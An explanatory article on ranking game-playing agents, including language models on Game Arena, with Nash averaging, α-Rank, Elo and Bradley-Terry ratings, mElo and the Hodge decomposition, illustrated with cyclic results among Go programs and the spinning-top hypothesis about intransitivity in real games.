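# Ranking game-playing agents against populations of opponents: Nash averaging, α-Rank and related methods

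## Turning matches between agents into a table of results

Researchers usually evaluate programs that play chess, Go or poker by matching them against one another. An agent is one fixed program or trained model, and a population is the set of agents that play each other and share a ranking. If agent A beats both B and C, and B beats C, ranking them is easy and A comes first. But sometimes A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, a pattern called cyclic dominance or intransitivity. Any ranking of the three then contradicts at least one of these results.

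The oldest methods for ranking a population of agents take each agent's average score or fit an Elo rating, a single number per agent that one can use to estimate who will win. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) proposed Nash averaging, which draws on game theory. *α-Rank* (Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2019) uses a model from evolutionary biology. Other researchers have adapted the rules of elections. All of these methods start from a table of measured results, and how one builds that table partly determines what a ranking can mean.

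### Sequential games and policies

Chess, Go and poker are sequential games, in which players make a series of moves. In some of these games, each player sees only part of what has happened. Kuhn poker, which the mathematician H. W. Kuhn devised around 1950, is about the smallest interesting example. Two players each put in one chip and receive one card from a deck of three (Jack, Queen, King); the third card stays hidden. The first player checks or bets one more chip. If the first player bets, the second folds or calls. If the first player checks, the second can also check, which ends the hand, or bet, and the first must then fold or call. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

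In Kuhn poker, a player who holds the Queen cannot tell whether the opponent has the Jack or the King, so the player must make the same decision in both cases. Game theorists group positions that a player cannot tell apart into one information set. Each player in Kuhn poker has six information sets (Farina, 2024, *Foundations of extensive-form games*). The first player has one per card for the opening move and one per card for the reply to a bet. The second player has one per card after a check and one per card after a bet.

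A policy gives, for every information set, either an action or the probabilities of choosing each action. A policy that involves no chance is called a pure strategy. The number of pure strategies is the product of the number of actions at each information set, so a player with six information sets and two actions at each has 2⁶ = 64. With 64 for each player, there are 64 × 64 = 4,096 ways to pair them. *Kuhn Poker Description*, a worked computer analysis of the game, reports the same figure.

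A computer can go through 4,096 pairings quickly, but the number of pure strategies grows exponentially with the size of the game. Three-player Kuhn poker adds one player and one card, which gives each player 16 information sets, according to *Variable Bound Tightening for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026). With two actions at each, every player has 65,536 pure strategies, and there are about 280 trillion combinations of three. *Navigating the Landscape of Multiplayer Games* (2020) points out that even tic-tac-toe has an enormous number of pure strategies. For Go or full-size poker, nobody can list the policies, let alone compare them. These counts also leave out policies that choose their moves partly at random.

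### Agents as moves in a meta-game

Researchers avoid this problem by comparing only the policies that somebody has built. They model the comparison as a much simpler game, the meta-game, in which each player's only move is to choose an agent from a list. The chosen agents then play the real game, and each player's payoff is the average result of the chosen agent. The meta-game is also commonly called an "empirical game" because its payoffs come from observation rather than from the rules.

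The researcher fixes the list of agents, has every pair play a number of matches, and enters each pair's average result in a payoff table, a grid with one row and one column per agent. A population of nine agents has 36 different pairs, which is manageable, but the work grows quickly when more than two agents take part in each match. With three players and three agents, the table has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 cells, or only ten distinct line-ups if it does not matter which player chose which agent. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024) give an example of this size in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, with three bidders in a series of auctions and three bidding rules. They ran 10,000 simulations of each line-up to fill the table.

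Reducing the real game to a meta-game loses information. The table records who played whom and how the matches ended, but not the moves. It covers only a small selection of the possible policies, and its entries are estimates from a limited number of matches. Any ranking computed from it is relative to the agents in the table.

The approach comes from the study of markets. Michael Wellman and colleagues find the earliest published case in William Walsh's 2001 doctoral dissertation, which used simulation to estimate how different bidding strategies would do against each other in a supply-chain auction. In 2002 Walsh and a group of IBM researchers argued for analysing games this way in general, with examples of up to twenty traders choosing among three strategies. Wellman's group at the University of Michigan then developed the method over many years, under the name empirical game-theoretic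 analysis. The method was attractive because simulation could supply the payoffs for auctions and markets that were too complicated for anyone to write them down by hand. DeepMind researchers later applied the same tools to their programs for Go and other games, where payoffs are similarly hard to write down.

### Seats, payoffs and roles

Many games favour one seat over another. In Kuhn poker, the first player loses about 0.056 chips per hand on average when both sides play optimally. In Go, Black has the advantage of moving first, so tournament rules give White extra points, called komi. An agent that played most of its matches from the better seat would look stronger than it is.

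The usual remedy is to swap seats: each pair plays equally often both ways round, and the table records the average. Suppose that *u*(A, B) is the average number of chips that A wins when A sits first and B second. When they change places, A wins −*u*(B, A), since whatever one player wins the other loses. The entry for A against B is then

½ [*u*(A, B) − *u*(B, A)].

By this formula, an agent scores exactly zero against a copy of itself, and B's entry against A is A's entry against B with the sign reversed. Averaging over the two seats hides any difference between them, so an agent that plays very well from the first seat and badly from the second may appear mediocre.

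The formula relies on the game being zero-sum, meaning that the players' payoffs add up to zero in every outcome. A pair's two win rates add up to one (if a draw counts as half a win), so subtracting one half from each makes them zero-sum. In a general-sum game the payoffs need not add up to zero, and both players can gain or lose together. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026) studies a general-sum meta-game in which two firms each choose an algorithm to set their prices. When the firms had the same costs, the game had an equilibrium in which both earned profits about 70 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. Neither algorithm beat the other, so a ranking by wins would not have shown that both firms gained.

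A game is symmetric if all players pick from the same list of agents and a player's payoff depends only on which agents are in play, not on who chose them. Seat swapping turns Go and two-player poker into symmetric meta-games, but it does not help where the roles really differ. In the board game Scotland Yard, where a team of detectives hunts a fugitive, a program may be able to play only a detective. Each role then needs its own list of agents, with one role's agents in the rows of the table and the other's in the columns. Luo and colleagues likewise had to train and sample separate algorithms for each firm when they gave one firm lower costs than the other.

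The way researchers set up an experiment can also change the roles and payoffs. In *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues (2018) built a table for Leduc poker, which uses a six-card deck. The first player chose among three learned policies and the second player among three others. Poker is zero-sum, but this version penalised illegal moves, and in most cells of the table both players lose on average.

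### Mixed strategies and Nash equilibrium

Once the results are in a table, one can ask what a sensible player of the meta-game would do. Rock-paper-scissors is the simplest case that contains a cycle. With one point for a win, the payoffs to the row player are:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| **Paper** | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | +1 | 0 |

Rock, paper and scissors each lose to one of the others, so no single choice is safe. A player can instead use a mixed strategy, which means choosing at random with fixed probabilities. An opponent can still exploit a player who chooses rock 40 per cent of the time, and paper and scissors 30 per cent each, because always playing paper earns an average of 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 points per round. If all three probabilities are one third, rock, paper and scissors each earn an average of zero against the mixture,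 so an opponent cannot exploit it.

When both players use this even mixture, neither can do better by changing alone. That is the definition of a Nash equilibrium, after the mathematician John Nash: a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by being the only one to switch. In symbols, if σᵢ is player *i*'s strategy and σ₋ᵢ stands for everyone else's, then for every player *i* and every alternative *s*,

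*u*ᵢ(σᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) ≥ *u*ᵢ(*s*, σ₋ᵢ).

In a meta-game the choices are agents, so a mixed strategy is a weighted team from which the player draws one agent at random before each match. In a two-player zero-sum meta-game, an equilibrium team earns on average at least the game's value, which is zero after seat swapping, against every agent in the table. This guarantee doesn't cover agents outside the table. A separate quantity, exploitability, measures how much the best possible opponent could win from the team, including opponents that nobody has built yet.

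Equilibrium gives less guidance in general-sum games. Wellman and colleagues use a standard example in which two people want to attend a concert together, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. Going together is worth 3 to the person who gets their preferred composer and 2 to the other, while going separately is worth nothing to either. Going to Bach together and going to Stravinsky together are both equilibria, but each person's payoff differs between them. A ranking method that relies on equilibrium therefore needs a way to choose when there are several equilibria.

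### Three Go programs that beat each other in a circle

A real example of a cycle comes from the tournament that Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) reported in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, the paper that introduced DeepMind's program AlphaGo. The full program combined several components, and the researchers also entered versions with some of them removed. One version searched ahead and judged positions with the value network alone, a neural network that estimates who is winning. Another had only the policy network, which proposes moves, and did not evaluate positions at all. Zen, a commercial program, was among the strongest Go programs before AlphaGo. Tuyls and colleagues noticed that these three form a cycle, and Balduzzi and colleagues give the share of games that the program in each row won against the program in each column:

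| | AlphaGo (value) | AlphaGo (policy) | Zen |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AlphaGo (value)** | – | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| **AlphaGo (policy)** | 0.3 | – | 1.0 |
| **Zen** | 0.6 | 0.0 | – |

The value version usually beats the policy version, the policy version always beats Zen, and Zen usually beats the value version. Subtracting one half from each winner's win rate gives margins of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1, in that order.

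These 2016 results are useful only as an illustration. The full AlphaGo of that year already won at least 99 per cent of its games against each of the three. The numbers are also uncertain. Silver and colleagues give a 95 per cent confidence interval of 12 to 77 per cent for the value version's win rate against Zen, which is what two wins in five games would produce, so the value version could easily be the stronger player. The policy version's perfect score against Zen is also odd, because the same version won only 8 per cent of its games against CrazyStone, a program that finished close to Zen in the tournament's ratings.

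The table has no obvious winner, and the methods differ in whether a ranking is meant to predict results, to find agents that no opponent can beat, or to identify which agents would survive competition. For prediction, the ratings should reproduce the win rates in the table as closely as possible. A player who has to face an unknown opponent from the population cares more about never being at a disadvantage. None of the three programs offers that on its own, but a weighted mix of them can. Omidshafiei and colleagues designed α-Rank for the third aim, and they describe it as descriptive rather than prescriptive. It models players who keep copying whatever is currently winning, and it ranks agents by how much of the time they remain in use.

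## Average scores and Elo ratings, and how cycles mislead them

The simplest way to rank agents is to average each row of the payoff table. Of the three Go programs, the policy version wins 30 per cent of its games against the value version and all of its games against Zen, so its average win rate is 0.65. The value version averages 0.55 and Zen 0.30. The policy version ranks first because of its games against Zen, although it usually loses to the second-placed value version.

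An average win rate estimates how often an agent would beat an opponent drawn at random from the population, which is sufficient for some purposes. But a very high win rate against one weak opponent can offset narrow losses to several strong ones.

Something like this happened in a poker tournament on Game Arena, Kaggle's platform for matches between language models. Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Game Arena*, had ten models play two-player Texas hold'em, with 20,000 hands for every pair. They dealt each set of cards twice, with the seats swapped, to reduce the effect of luck. They ranked the models by winnings per 100 hands, measured in big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets). GPT-5.2 came first with 46.6, o3 second with 29.7 and Grok 4 third with 27.1. Yet Grok 4 had a winning record in only three of its nine pairings, while o3 won or drew eight. Grok 4 did best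 against GPT-5 mini, the weakest model, winning 90 per cent of their matches. GPT-5 mini lost 94.9 big blinds per 100 hands, about two thirds of the four losing models' combined losses.

Grok 4's third place was a valid result, because the organisers had told the models to maximise their expected winnings, and a player can do that by winning a lot from weak opponents and losing a little to strong ones. But that ranking depends on GPT-5 mini being in the tournament. Readers who want to know how Grok 4 would do against the other leading models have to look at the results of the individual pairings.

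Ananda Kumar (2026), in *Alpha-Kitten*, found a similar split among 50 agents for the card game Exploding Kittens. The agent that won the most games ranked only eighth by number of opponents beaten. The difference came from the training methods, some of which produced agents that beat weak opponents by wide margins, while others produced agents that narrowly beat nearly every opponent.

### How Elo ratings work

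The physicist Arpad Elo designed his rating system for chess players around 1960. Each player *i* has a rating *r*ᵢ, and the predicted probability that *i* beats *j* is

p̂ᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + 10^((*r*ⱼ − *r*ᵢ)/400)).

The predicted win rate depends only on the difference between the two ratings. It is 76 per cent for a 200-point lead and 91 per cent for a 400-point lead.

After each game, both ratings move towards the result. If *S* is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and ½ for a draw, then

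*r*ᵢ ← *r*ᵢ + *K*(*S* − p̂ᵢⱼ),

and the opponent's rating changes by the same amount in the other direction. The constant *K* is often 16 or 32. With *K* = 32, a player rated 1500 who beats one rated 1700 gains 24 points, because the system gave that result a probability of only 24 per cent. If the favourite wins as expected, only 8 points change hands.

This update is a form of gradient descent, the standard method of fitting a model by repeatedly nudging its numbers in whichever direction reduces the error. Here the error for one game is

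−*S* log p̂ᵢⱼ − (1 − *S*) log(1 − p̂ᵢⱼ),

which is small if the system gave a high probability to what actually happened. The slope of this error with respect to *r*ᵢ is proportional to p̂ᵢⱼ − *S*, so Elo's rule takes one step downhill after every game.

The Bradley-Terry model uses the same curve but fits the ratings to all the results at once, so the order of the games doesn't matter. This suits computer programs, whose strength does not change between games. Many leaderboards fit a Bradley-Terry model and report the ratings as "Elo".

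Elo ratings stop drifting when each player's unexpected wins balance that player's unexpected losses. Balduzzi and colleagues state this as a condition on the table. If every pair plays equally often, the ratings are at a fixed point exactly when each agent's predicted win rates add up to the same total as its observed win rates:

Σⱼ p̂ᵢⱼ = Σⱼ pᵢⱼ for every agent *i*.

The ratings thus depend only on the row totals. Which opponents an agent won against makes no difference.

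### Elo and the three Go programs

Fitting Elo to the three Go programs alone gives the policy version 74 points, the value version 25 and Zen −99, on a scale where the average is zero. Balduzzi and colleagues fitted eight programs together, namely Zen and seven versions of AlphaGo, which changes the predictions somewhat:

| Win rate | Observed | Elo, three programs | Elo, eight programs |
|---|---|---|---|
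| **Value against policy** | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| **Policy against Zen** | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| **Zen against value** | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.42 |

Both versions of Elo predict the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. They correctly favour the policy version over Zen but underestimate its win rate. Ranking the value version first, the policy version second and Zen third would have matched two of the three results. Elo doesn't produce that order because each program's predicted win rates must have the same sum as its observed ones. In the fit to three programs, the value version's predicted win rates of 0.43 and 0.67 add up to 1.10, as do its observed win rates of 0.70 and 0.40.

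Very different tables can therefore lead to the same ratings. Suppose the cycle ran the other way, with the policy version winning 90 per cent of its games against the value version, the value version winning every game against Zen, and Zen winning 60 per cent against the policy version. Every pairing would have a different winner, but the row totals would still be 1.30 for the policy version, 1.10 for the value version and 0.60 for Zen, so all three programs would keep the same ratings.

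*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) explains the problem by counting. A table for *n* agents has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 free entries, one for each pair, while a set of ratings has only *n* − 1 free numbers, since adding the same amount to every rating changes nothing. For the eight Go programs, 7 numbers have to describe 28 pairings.

Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) proved in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* that fitted Elo ratings and average win rates rank agents in the same order when all the agents have played each other equally often. Elo is more useful when the schedule is incomplete, because it accounts for the strength of each agent's opponents.

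Elo can misrank agents even when there is no cycle. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of Elo*, describe a family of three-player games in which A beats both B and C, and B beats C. Suppose A wins 65 per cent of its games against each opponent, and B wins every game against C. A's win rates add up to 1.30, but B's add up to 0.35 + 1.00 = 1.35, so B gets the higher rating despite usually losing to A. Bertrand and colleagues conclude that Elo needs a game to be additive as well as transitive, meaning that A's advantage over C is the sum of A's advantage over B and B's advantage over C.

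### Separating the cyclic part of a table

Additivity is easiest to check with log-odds. If agent *i* beats agent *j* with probability *p*, the log-odds are log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is zero for an even match, 0.85 for a win rate of 70 per cent and −0.85 for 30 per cent. Under Elo, the log-odds are simply the difference between two ratings, up to a constant factor. Going round any three agents, the differences must then cancel out:

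log(pᵢⱼ/pⱼᵢ) + log(pⱼₖ/pₖⱼ) + log(pₖᵢ/pᵢₖ) = 0.

Balduzzi and colleagues show that some set of Elo ratings reproduces the whole table if and only if the sum is zero for every three agents.

The Go programs fail badly, since all three terms are positive. The policy version's perfect score against Zen has infinite log-odds. Replacing that win rate of 1 with 0.99 gives 0.85 + 4.60 + 0.41, or about 5.85 if the terms are added before rounding.

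Tables estimated from a limited number of games almost never pass the test exactly, so it helps to know how large the failure is. The Hodge decomposition, which mathematicians first developed for studying flows and fields, splits a log-odds table into a transitive part and a cyclic part. One first averages each agent's row, counting zero for the agent against itself. With the 0.99 in place, this gives 1.25 for the policy version, 0.15 for the value version and −1.40 for Zen. The transitive part of each entry is the difference between the two agents' averages. Whatever remains is the cyclic part:

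| Log-odds | Observed | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Value over policy** | 0.85 | −1.10 | 1.95 |
| **Policy over Zen** | 4.60 | 2.65 | 1.95 |
| **Zen over value** | 0.41 | −1.54 | 1.95 |

Elo picks the wrong favourite in the two pairings where the cyclic part is larger than the transitive part and has the opposite sign. The exact figures depend on the value that replaces the perfect score (0.95 would give a cyclic part of 1.40), but the signs stay the same.

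If a table has no cyclic part, the row averages equal the Elo ratings up to a scale factor. Otherwise the two can differ slightly, because Elo matches total win rates, not total log-odds. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) builds the same split into a statistical model that estimates the cycles alongside the ratings.

### Multidimensional Elo

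Balduzzi and colleagues use the decomposition to extend Elo. Their multidimensional Elo, or mElo, gives each agent some extra numbers to describe its part in the cycles. The simplest version, mElo₂, adds two numbers, *a* and *b*, to each rating:

log-odds of *i* over *j* = (*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ) + (*a*ᵢ*b*ⱼ − *b*ᵢ*a*ⱼ).

Swapping the two agents reverses the sign. Each agent's two numbers are the coordinates of a point on a plane. An agent has an extra advantage over agents less than half a turn anticlockwise from it around the centre, and a disadvantage against those less than half a turn clockwise. Three points evenly spaced on a circle around the centre produce a rock-paper-scissors cycle. With the perfect score set to 0.99, three such points 1.5 units from the centre reproduce the cyclic part of the Go table.

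On the eight Go programs, mElo₂ reduced the overall error from 0.85 to 0.35, where the error is the square root of the summed squared differences between predicted and observed win rates. It also predicted the right favourite in all three pairings of the cycle, giving value a 0.72 chance of beating policy, policy a 0.98 chance of beating Zen, and Zen a 0.55 chance of beating value. But a close fit is to be expected, because mElo₂ uses 24 parameters to fit only 28 pairings.

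Predicting unseen results is a harder test. Bertrand and colleagues hid a fifth of the entries in tables from many games and compared how well several methods predicted them. Their own method, the disc decomposition, was the most accurate on average. It uses pairs of numbers like mElo's but has no separate rating. It used fewer numbers than mElo, and its advantage over Elo was largest in strongly cyclic games such as Kuhn poker. On tables of pure noise, methods with more numbers did worse because they fitted the noise.

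In games without cycles, the disc decomposition can be read as giving each agent a strength *u* and a consistency *v*, with the log-odds of *i* beating *j* equal to *v*ᵢ*v*ⱼ(*u*ᵢ − *u*ⱼ). A very consistent agent nearly always beats weaker opponents and nearly always loses to stronger ones. Adding the consistency parameter is enough to rank A above B in the three-player example that Elo gets wrong.

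Neither method determines which agent is best when the agents really form a cycle. The rating *r*ᵢ in mElo is still an average over the agent's row, so mElo can predict that the value version will beat the policy version but rate the policy version higher.

### Ratings that depend on the schedule

So far every pair has played equally often, but organisers often match some pairs more than others. When there are cycles, this affects the ratings, and playing more games does not remove the effect. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity*, proved that Elo has exactly one fixed point as long as the schedule links all the players, directly or through others. But if the table is not additive, that point depends on how often each pair meets.

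Their proof considers schedules with only just enough pairings to link all the players. For the three Go programs, such a schedule leaves out one pairing, and which program comes first depends on which pairing is missing. If Zen and the policy version never meet, Zen comes first, because it beats the value version, which beats the policy version. If Zen and the value version never meet, the value version comes first. If the value and policy versions never meet, the policy version comes first. Each ranking agrees with every result on its schedule.

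An extreme case is to rate every agent against one common opponent. *CHSM8* (2026), a project that trained chess models to follow style instructions, rated its models and several public ones by their scores against the chess engine Stockfish, set to a level of 2000. One of its models was rated 1890, and two rival models were rated 2001 and 2021. These ratings imply that it should have scored about 35 and 32 per cent against the rivals, but it scored 57.5 and 56.1 per cent. The researchers therefore also fitted a Bradley-Terry model to all 64,746 games between the models and engines. They warn that the fitted ratings' error margins are too narrow, because one number per model cannot account for the cycles that remain.

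### Clones

A clone is an agent added to the population that is a copy of an existing agent or has identical results. Near-copies are common. For example, a training run saves many versions of the same program, and developers may enter several of them in one tournament.

Balduzzi and colleagues illustrate the effect with three agents in a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 99 per cent of the time. Every agent's average log-odds are zero, so the three are tied. Adding a second copy of C gives A another opponent it loses to and B another it beats. A's average falls to −1.15 and B's rises to 1.15, while both copies of C stay at zero. B now appears to be the best agent, although the copy adds no new information about any of them.

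With the Go programs, copies of the value version are enough to put any of the three in first place. If copies score 0.5 against each other, the average win rates are:

| Copies of the value version | Value | Policy | Zen |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| **4** | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| **7** | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.53 |

The policy version loses to the value version, so each new copy of the value version lowers the policy version's average score. With four copies, the policy version has fallen from first to last. Zen beats the value version, so its average keeps rising. Elo gives the same rankings as long as all the entrants play each other equally often.

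Copies of an agent also distort Elo's predictions when there is no cycle. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three agents, in which A beats B 55 per cent of the time, B beats C 52 per cent and A beats C 90 per cent. When Elo is fitted to these three alone, it predicts that A will beat C 78 per cent of the time, which is already too low. With ten copies of B, the prediction drops to 63 per cent. Most games then involve B, and those games are close, so the best fit puts all the ratings close together. Lanctot and colleagues add that mElo can model cycles but can be manipulated with copies just as easily.

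Near-copies can distort rankings too. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) treats prompts as players alongside the models that answer them. As the researchers added near-copies of prompts on which one Gemini model did badly, the models' Elo ratings became steadily more skewed. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) added eight near-copies to a set of eight agents, each copy ranked just above or just below its original. It scored several ranking methods on the original eight only. Their errors generally rose with the copies added, especially in identifying the top three.

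A rating method is clone-invariant if adding copies of an agent does not change the other agents' ratings. Average scores, Elo and mElo lack this property, but Nash averaging has it because it weights opponents by an equilibrium of the meta-game instead of counting them equally. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) ext
ends the property to games with more than two players and games that are not zero-sum.

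Clone invariance is desirable if the population is an arbitrary collection of available programs, because entering the same program twice should not change the ranking. But if the population reflects the opponents that an agent will actually meet, and half of those use the same program, then that program should get half the weight. Lanctot and colleagues similarly point out that when a test is made up of separate tasks, a method that ignores copies of a task removes a simple way to give important tasks more weight.

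### Why leaderboards still use Elo

Despite these problems, Elo-style ratings remain the usual choice for public leaderboards. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) ranks 39 language models on Game Arena by fitting one Bradley-Terry model to 147,015 matches in ten games, giving each game the same total weight. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 424 points, 63 ahead of Gemini 4 Argon, which gives it a predicted win rate of about 59 per cent against Argon. *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogames* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of rating for three-player board games, after converting each finishing order into wins and losses between pairs of players.

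A set of ratings is short, easy to read and quick to compute. It also lets us compare two agents that have never met, as long as they have opponents in common. Plomecka and colleagues used this to skip matches between models whose order was already clear, which removed 61.7 per cent of the matches in a full schedule.

They acknowledge that the leaderboard assumes a single transitive strength for each model across all ten games. The earlier Game Arena tournaments give some reason to doubt that assumption. Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the highest rating in chess but lost 15.2 big blinds per 100 hands at poker, while GPT-5.2 won the poker tournament and came fourth in chess.

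Elo often predicts well even where the assumption is false. Tang and colleagues tested the Bradley-Terry model on eight sets of real results, including online chess and Go, professional tennis, StarCraft and people's votes between language models' answers. Extra information improved the model's predictions on all eight, which should not happen if the model is correct. They then compared Elo and its close relatives Glicko and TrueSkill, which give each player a single strength, with two more flexible systems, a version of mElo and a simple record of each pair's past results. One of the three single-strength systems predicted best on seven of the eight datasets.

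Tang and colleagues explain this by splitting the prediction error into the error that would remain with the best possible model settings and the error from learning those settings from limited data. A more flexible system reduces the first but has more settings to learn. The StarCraft data contain 22,000 players with an average of 39 games each, so most pairs have never met and nobody could estimate a separate win rate for each pair. The exception was the card game Hearthstone, where a version of mElo predicted best. The "players" there were 27 types of deck with about 4,600 games each.

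A payoff table for a small population of agents usually resembles the Hearthstone data, with few entrants and many games between each pair, so it has enough data to fit a model that includes cycles. But even with plenty of data, such a model may not improve predictions. All five systems predicted the votes on language models almost equally well, despite about 23,000 votes per model, which suggests that those votes had little cyclic structure.

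## How much cyclic dominance real games contain

If cycles were rare, average scores and Elo ratings would be good enough for most populations of agents. How common cycles are depends on the game, but also on the measure used, the agents sampled and the number of games used to estimate each entry in the payoff table.

### Four measures of intransitivity

The simplest measure is the number of trios of agents that form a cycle. If there are no ties, every trio without a cycle contains exactly one agent that beats the other two. An agent that beats *w* opponents is that agent in *w*(*w* − 1)/2 trios, so a population of *n* agents has

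*n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 − Σᵢ *w*ᵢ(*w*ᵢ − 1)/2

cyclic trios. If coin flips decided every pairing, a quarter of all trios would be cycles, because two of the eight possible sets of results for three agents go round in a circle. Longer cycles need no separate check, since without ties every longer cycle has a three-agent cycle among its members. But the count ignores margins, and treats a win rate of 51 per cent like one of 99 per cent.

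Margins do affect the cyclic share of the table. In the Hodge decomposition, the sum of the squared entries in the log-odds table equals the sum for its transitive part plus the sum for its cyclic part, and the cyclic share is the cyclic part's fraction of that total. For the three Go programs, replacing the perfect score with 0.99 gives a cyclic share of 52 per cent, and replacing it with 0.95 gives 61 per cent. A table with no cycles can still have a cyclic share above zero. In the three-agent example that Elo misranks, A beats both B and C, so there is no cycle, but the cyclic share is 32 per cent if 0.99 replaces B's perfect score against C.

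Another approach is to look for strongly connected groups, which are sets of agents in which a chain of wins leads from any member to any other. Such groups can be very large even when cycles are few. Suppose each of 20 agents beats every agent ranked below it, except that the last beats the first. That upset makes only 18 of the 1,140 trios cyclic, but it puts all 20 agents in one group.

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, introduced a finer grouping, Nash clustering. They compute a Nash equilibrium of the whole table and put every agent with a positive weight into the first cluster. They repeat this with the remaining agents until none are left. If there are several equilibria, they use the one that spreads its weight most evenly. Without cycles or ties, each cluster contains one agent. In the 20-agent example, if all wins count the same,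 the first cluster contains the first, second and last agents, and the other 17 each have their own cluster.

Czarnecki and colleagues prove that the best mixture of agents from an earlier cluster at least breaks even against the best mixture from a later one. An individual agent can still lose to agents in later clusters. For example, the last of the 20 agents is in the top cluster because it beats the first, although it loses to every other agent.

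### The spinning-top hypothesis

Czarnecki and colleagues propose that most games people play for enjoyment have a structure like a spinning top. When policies are sorted by strength, cycles are rare among the weakest, very common in the middle and rare again among the strongest. The researchers reason that for a game to be worth playing, practice must improve a player's results, so stronger players must generally beat weaker ones. The game should also have several styles that counter one another, such as chess openings that work well only against certain replies. They expect this variety to matter less as players improve, until skill decides most games. Cycles are also rare among the weakest policies because few policies lose to everyone.

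The narrow tip has a firm basis in theory. In a two-player zero-sum game, an agent that plays perfectly from both seats does not lose on average to any opponent, so it cannot belong to a cycle. This does not establish how quickly cycles become rarer as agents approach perfect play.

Czarnecki and colleagues prove that enormous cycles exist in the middle of the scale. They construct agents that use their early moves to signal an identifying number. Each agent reads its opponent's number and looks up in a shared list which of the two should win, and both then play for that result. If each player can signal *n* bits while a win and a loss are both still possible, then for any pattern of wins and losses, including one long cycle, there is a set of 2ⁿ agents (rounded down) that produces it. Tic-tac-toe leaves room for 5.58 bits, enough for 47 agents. In Go, each player can fill one half of the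 board in any order, which gives about 1,000 bits and a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ agents. But these agents lose on purpose whenever the list requires it, so we can learn little from the proof about the agents people actually build.

To test the hypothesis, the researchers examined nine games: tic-tac-toe, a version of it in which completing a line loses, Connect Four, Hex on a 3×3 board, Go and Quoridor on 3×3 and 4×4 boards, and the video game StarCraft II. For each board game, they generated 2,000 agents from standard search programs. They varied how many moves ahead a program looked, from zero to nine, or how many games it simulated before moving, and ran every setting with 50 random seeds. Some agents tried to lose, so that the sample would include the weakest play. Each pair played twice, once with each agent moving first. Removing agents with identical results left about 1,000 per game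 on average. In all nine games, the Nash clusters were largest at medium strength and smaller towards both ends.

Other games did not fit this pattern. In Colonel Blotto, where two players secretly divide their troops among several battlefields, the clusters kept growing towards the top, and Kuhn poker looked similar. Both games reward unpredictability. Perfect play in Kuhn poker requires some random choices, but the table for that game contained only pure strategies, so it left out the policies that would form a narrow tip.

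### What the sampling could bias

A Nash cluster cannot be larger than the number of sampled agents at that level, so a bulge in the middle may partly reflect where the sample is densest. Czarnecki and colleagues also built an artificial table, giving each agent a strength drawn from a bell curve and each pair a random adjustment, and it too had the shape of a spinning top. They offer this table as a simple model of games of skill. But since a bell curve and random numbers are enough to produce the shape, finding it in a particular game is weaker evidence about that game. When they added noise to a cycle-free table generated from Elo ratings, the clusters grew considerably.

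Another problem with the StarCraft II results is that the 900 agents came from DeepMind's AlphaStar program, which repeatedly trained new agents to beat earlier ones. The earliest agents therefore lost to almost all the others, as if they had been designed to lose. Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that this distorted the lower half of the shape, and that they were studying AlphaStar's population more than StarCraft II itself.

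They also analysed tic-tac-toe without sampling, calculating how much room for signalling remains if both players must search a given number of moves ahead. The guaranteed cycle length fell rapidly as the search became deeper. This supports the claim that cyclic dominance narrows towards the top of the skill range, but only for a very small game.

### Cycles among human players

Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, looked for the same shape in human games from two online chess servers, Lichess and FICS. They had over a billion games available and sampled 120,000 per month from Lichess. They treated each range of Elo ratings as an agent, so each entry in their tables was the average result between players in two ranges. Both the number of three-agent cycles and the size of the Nash clusters peaked at ratings of about 1300 to 1700, on both servers and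 in every year from 2013 to 2020.

Most of the players are also in that range, which makes the result hard to interpret. Where the sample had no games between two rating ranges, Sanjaya and colleagues used Elo's prediction instead. Elo's predictions cannot form cycles, so this tends to remove cycles from the ends of the scale, where games are scarce. In the middle, neighbouring ranges are almost evenly matched, so small errors can reverse a result and create a cycle. Averaging over everyone with a similar rating also hides differences in individual style, which were the reason to expect cycles. *JiangJun* (2023) reports a similar shape for xiangqi, or Chinese chess, from a much smaller set of just over 10,000 online games.

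Bertrand and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the spinning-top hypothesis, studied individual players instead. They used 4.7 million Lichess games in which one player was rated at least 2400 and the other at least 2200. Their disc decomposition extracts the largest component of a table. This component is either fully transitive or contains a cycle through all the players. When they kept only pairs who had met more than 80 times, it was fully transitive. The result was less clear with fewer games per pair, as expected if noise caused the apparent cycles. In professional StarCraft II, the component was less transitive than in chess, even among pairs with more than 200 games.

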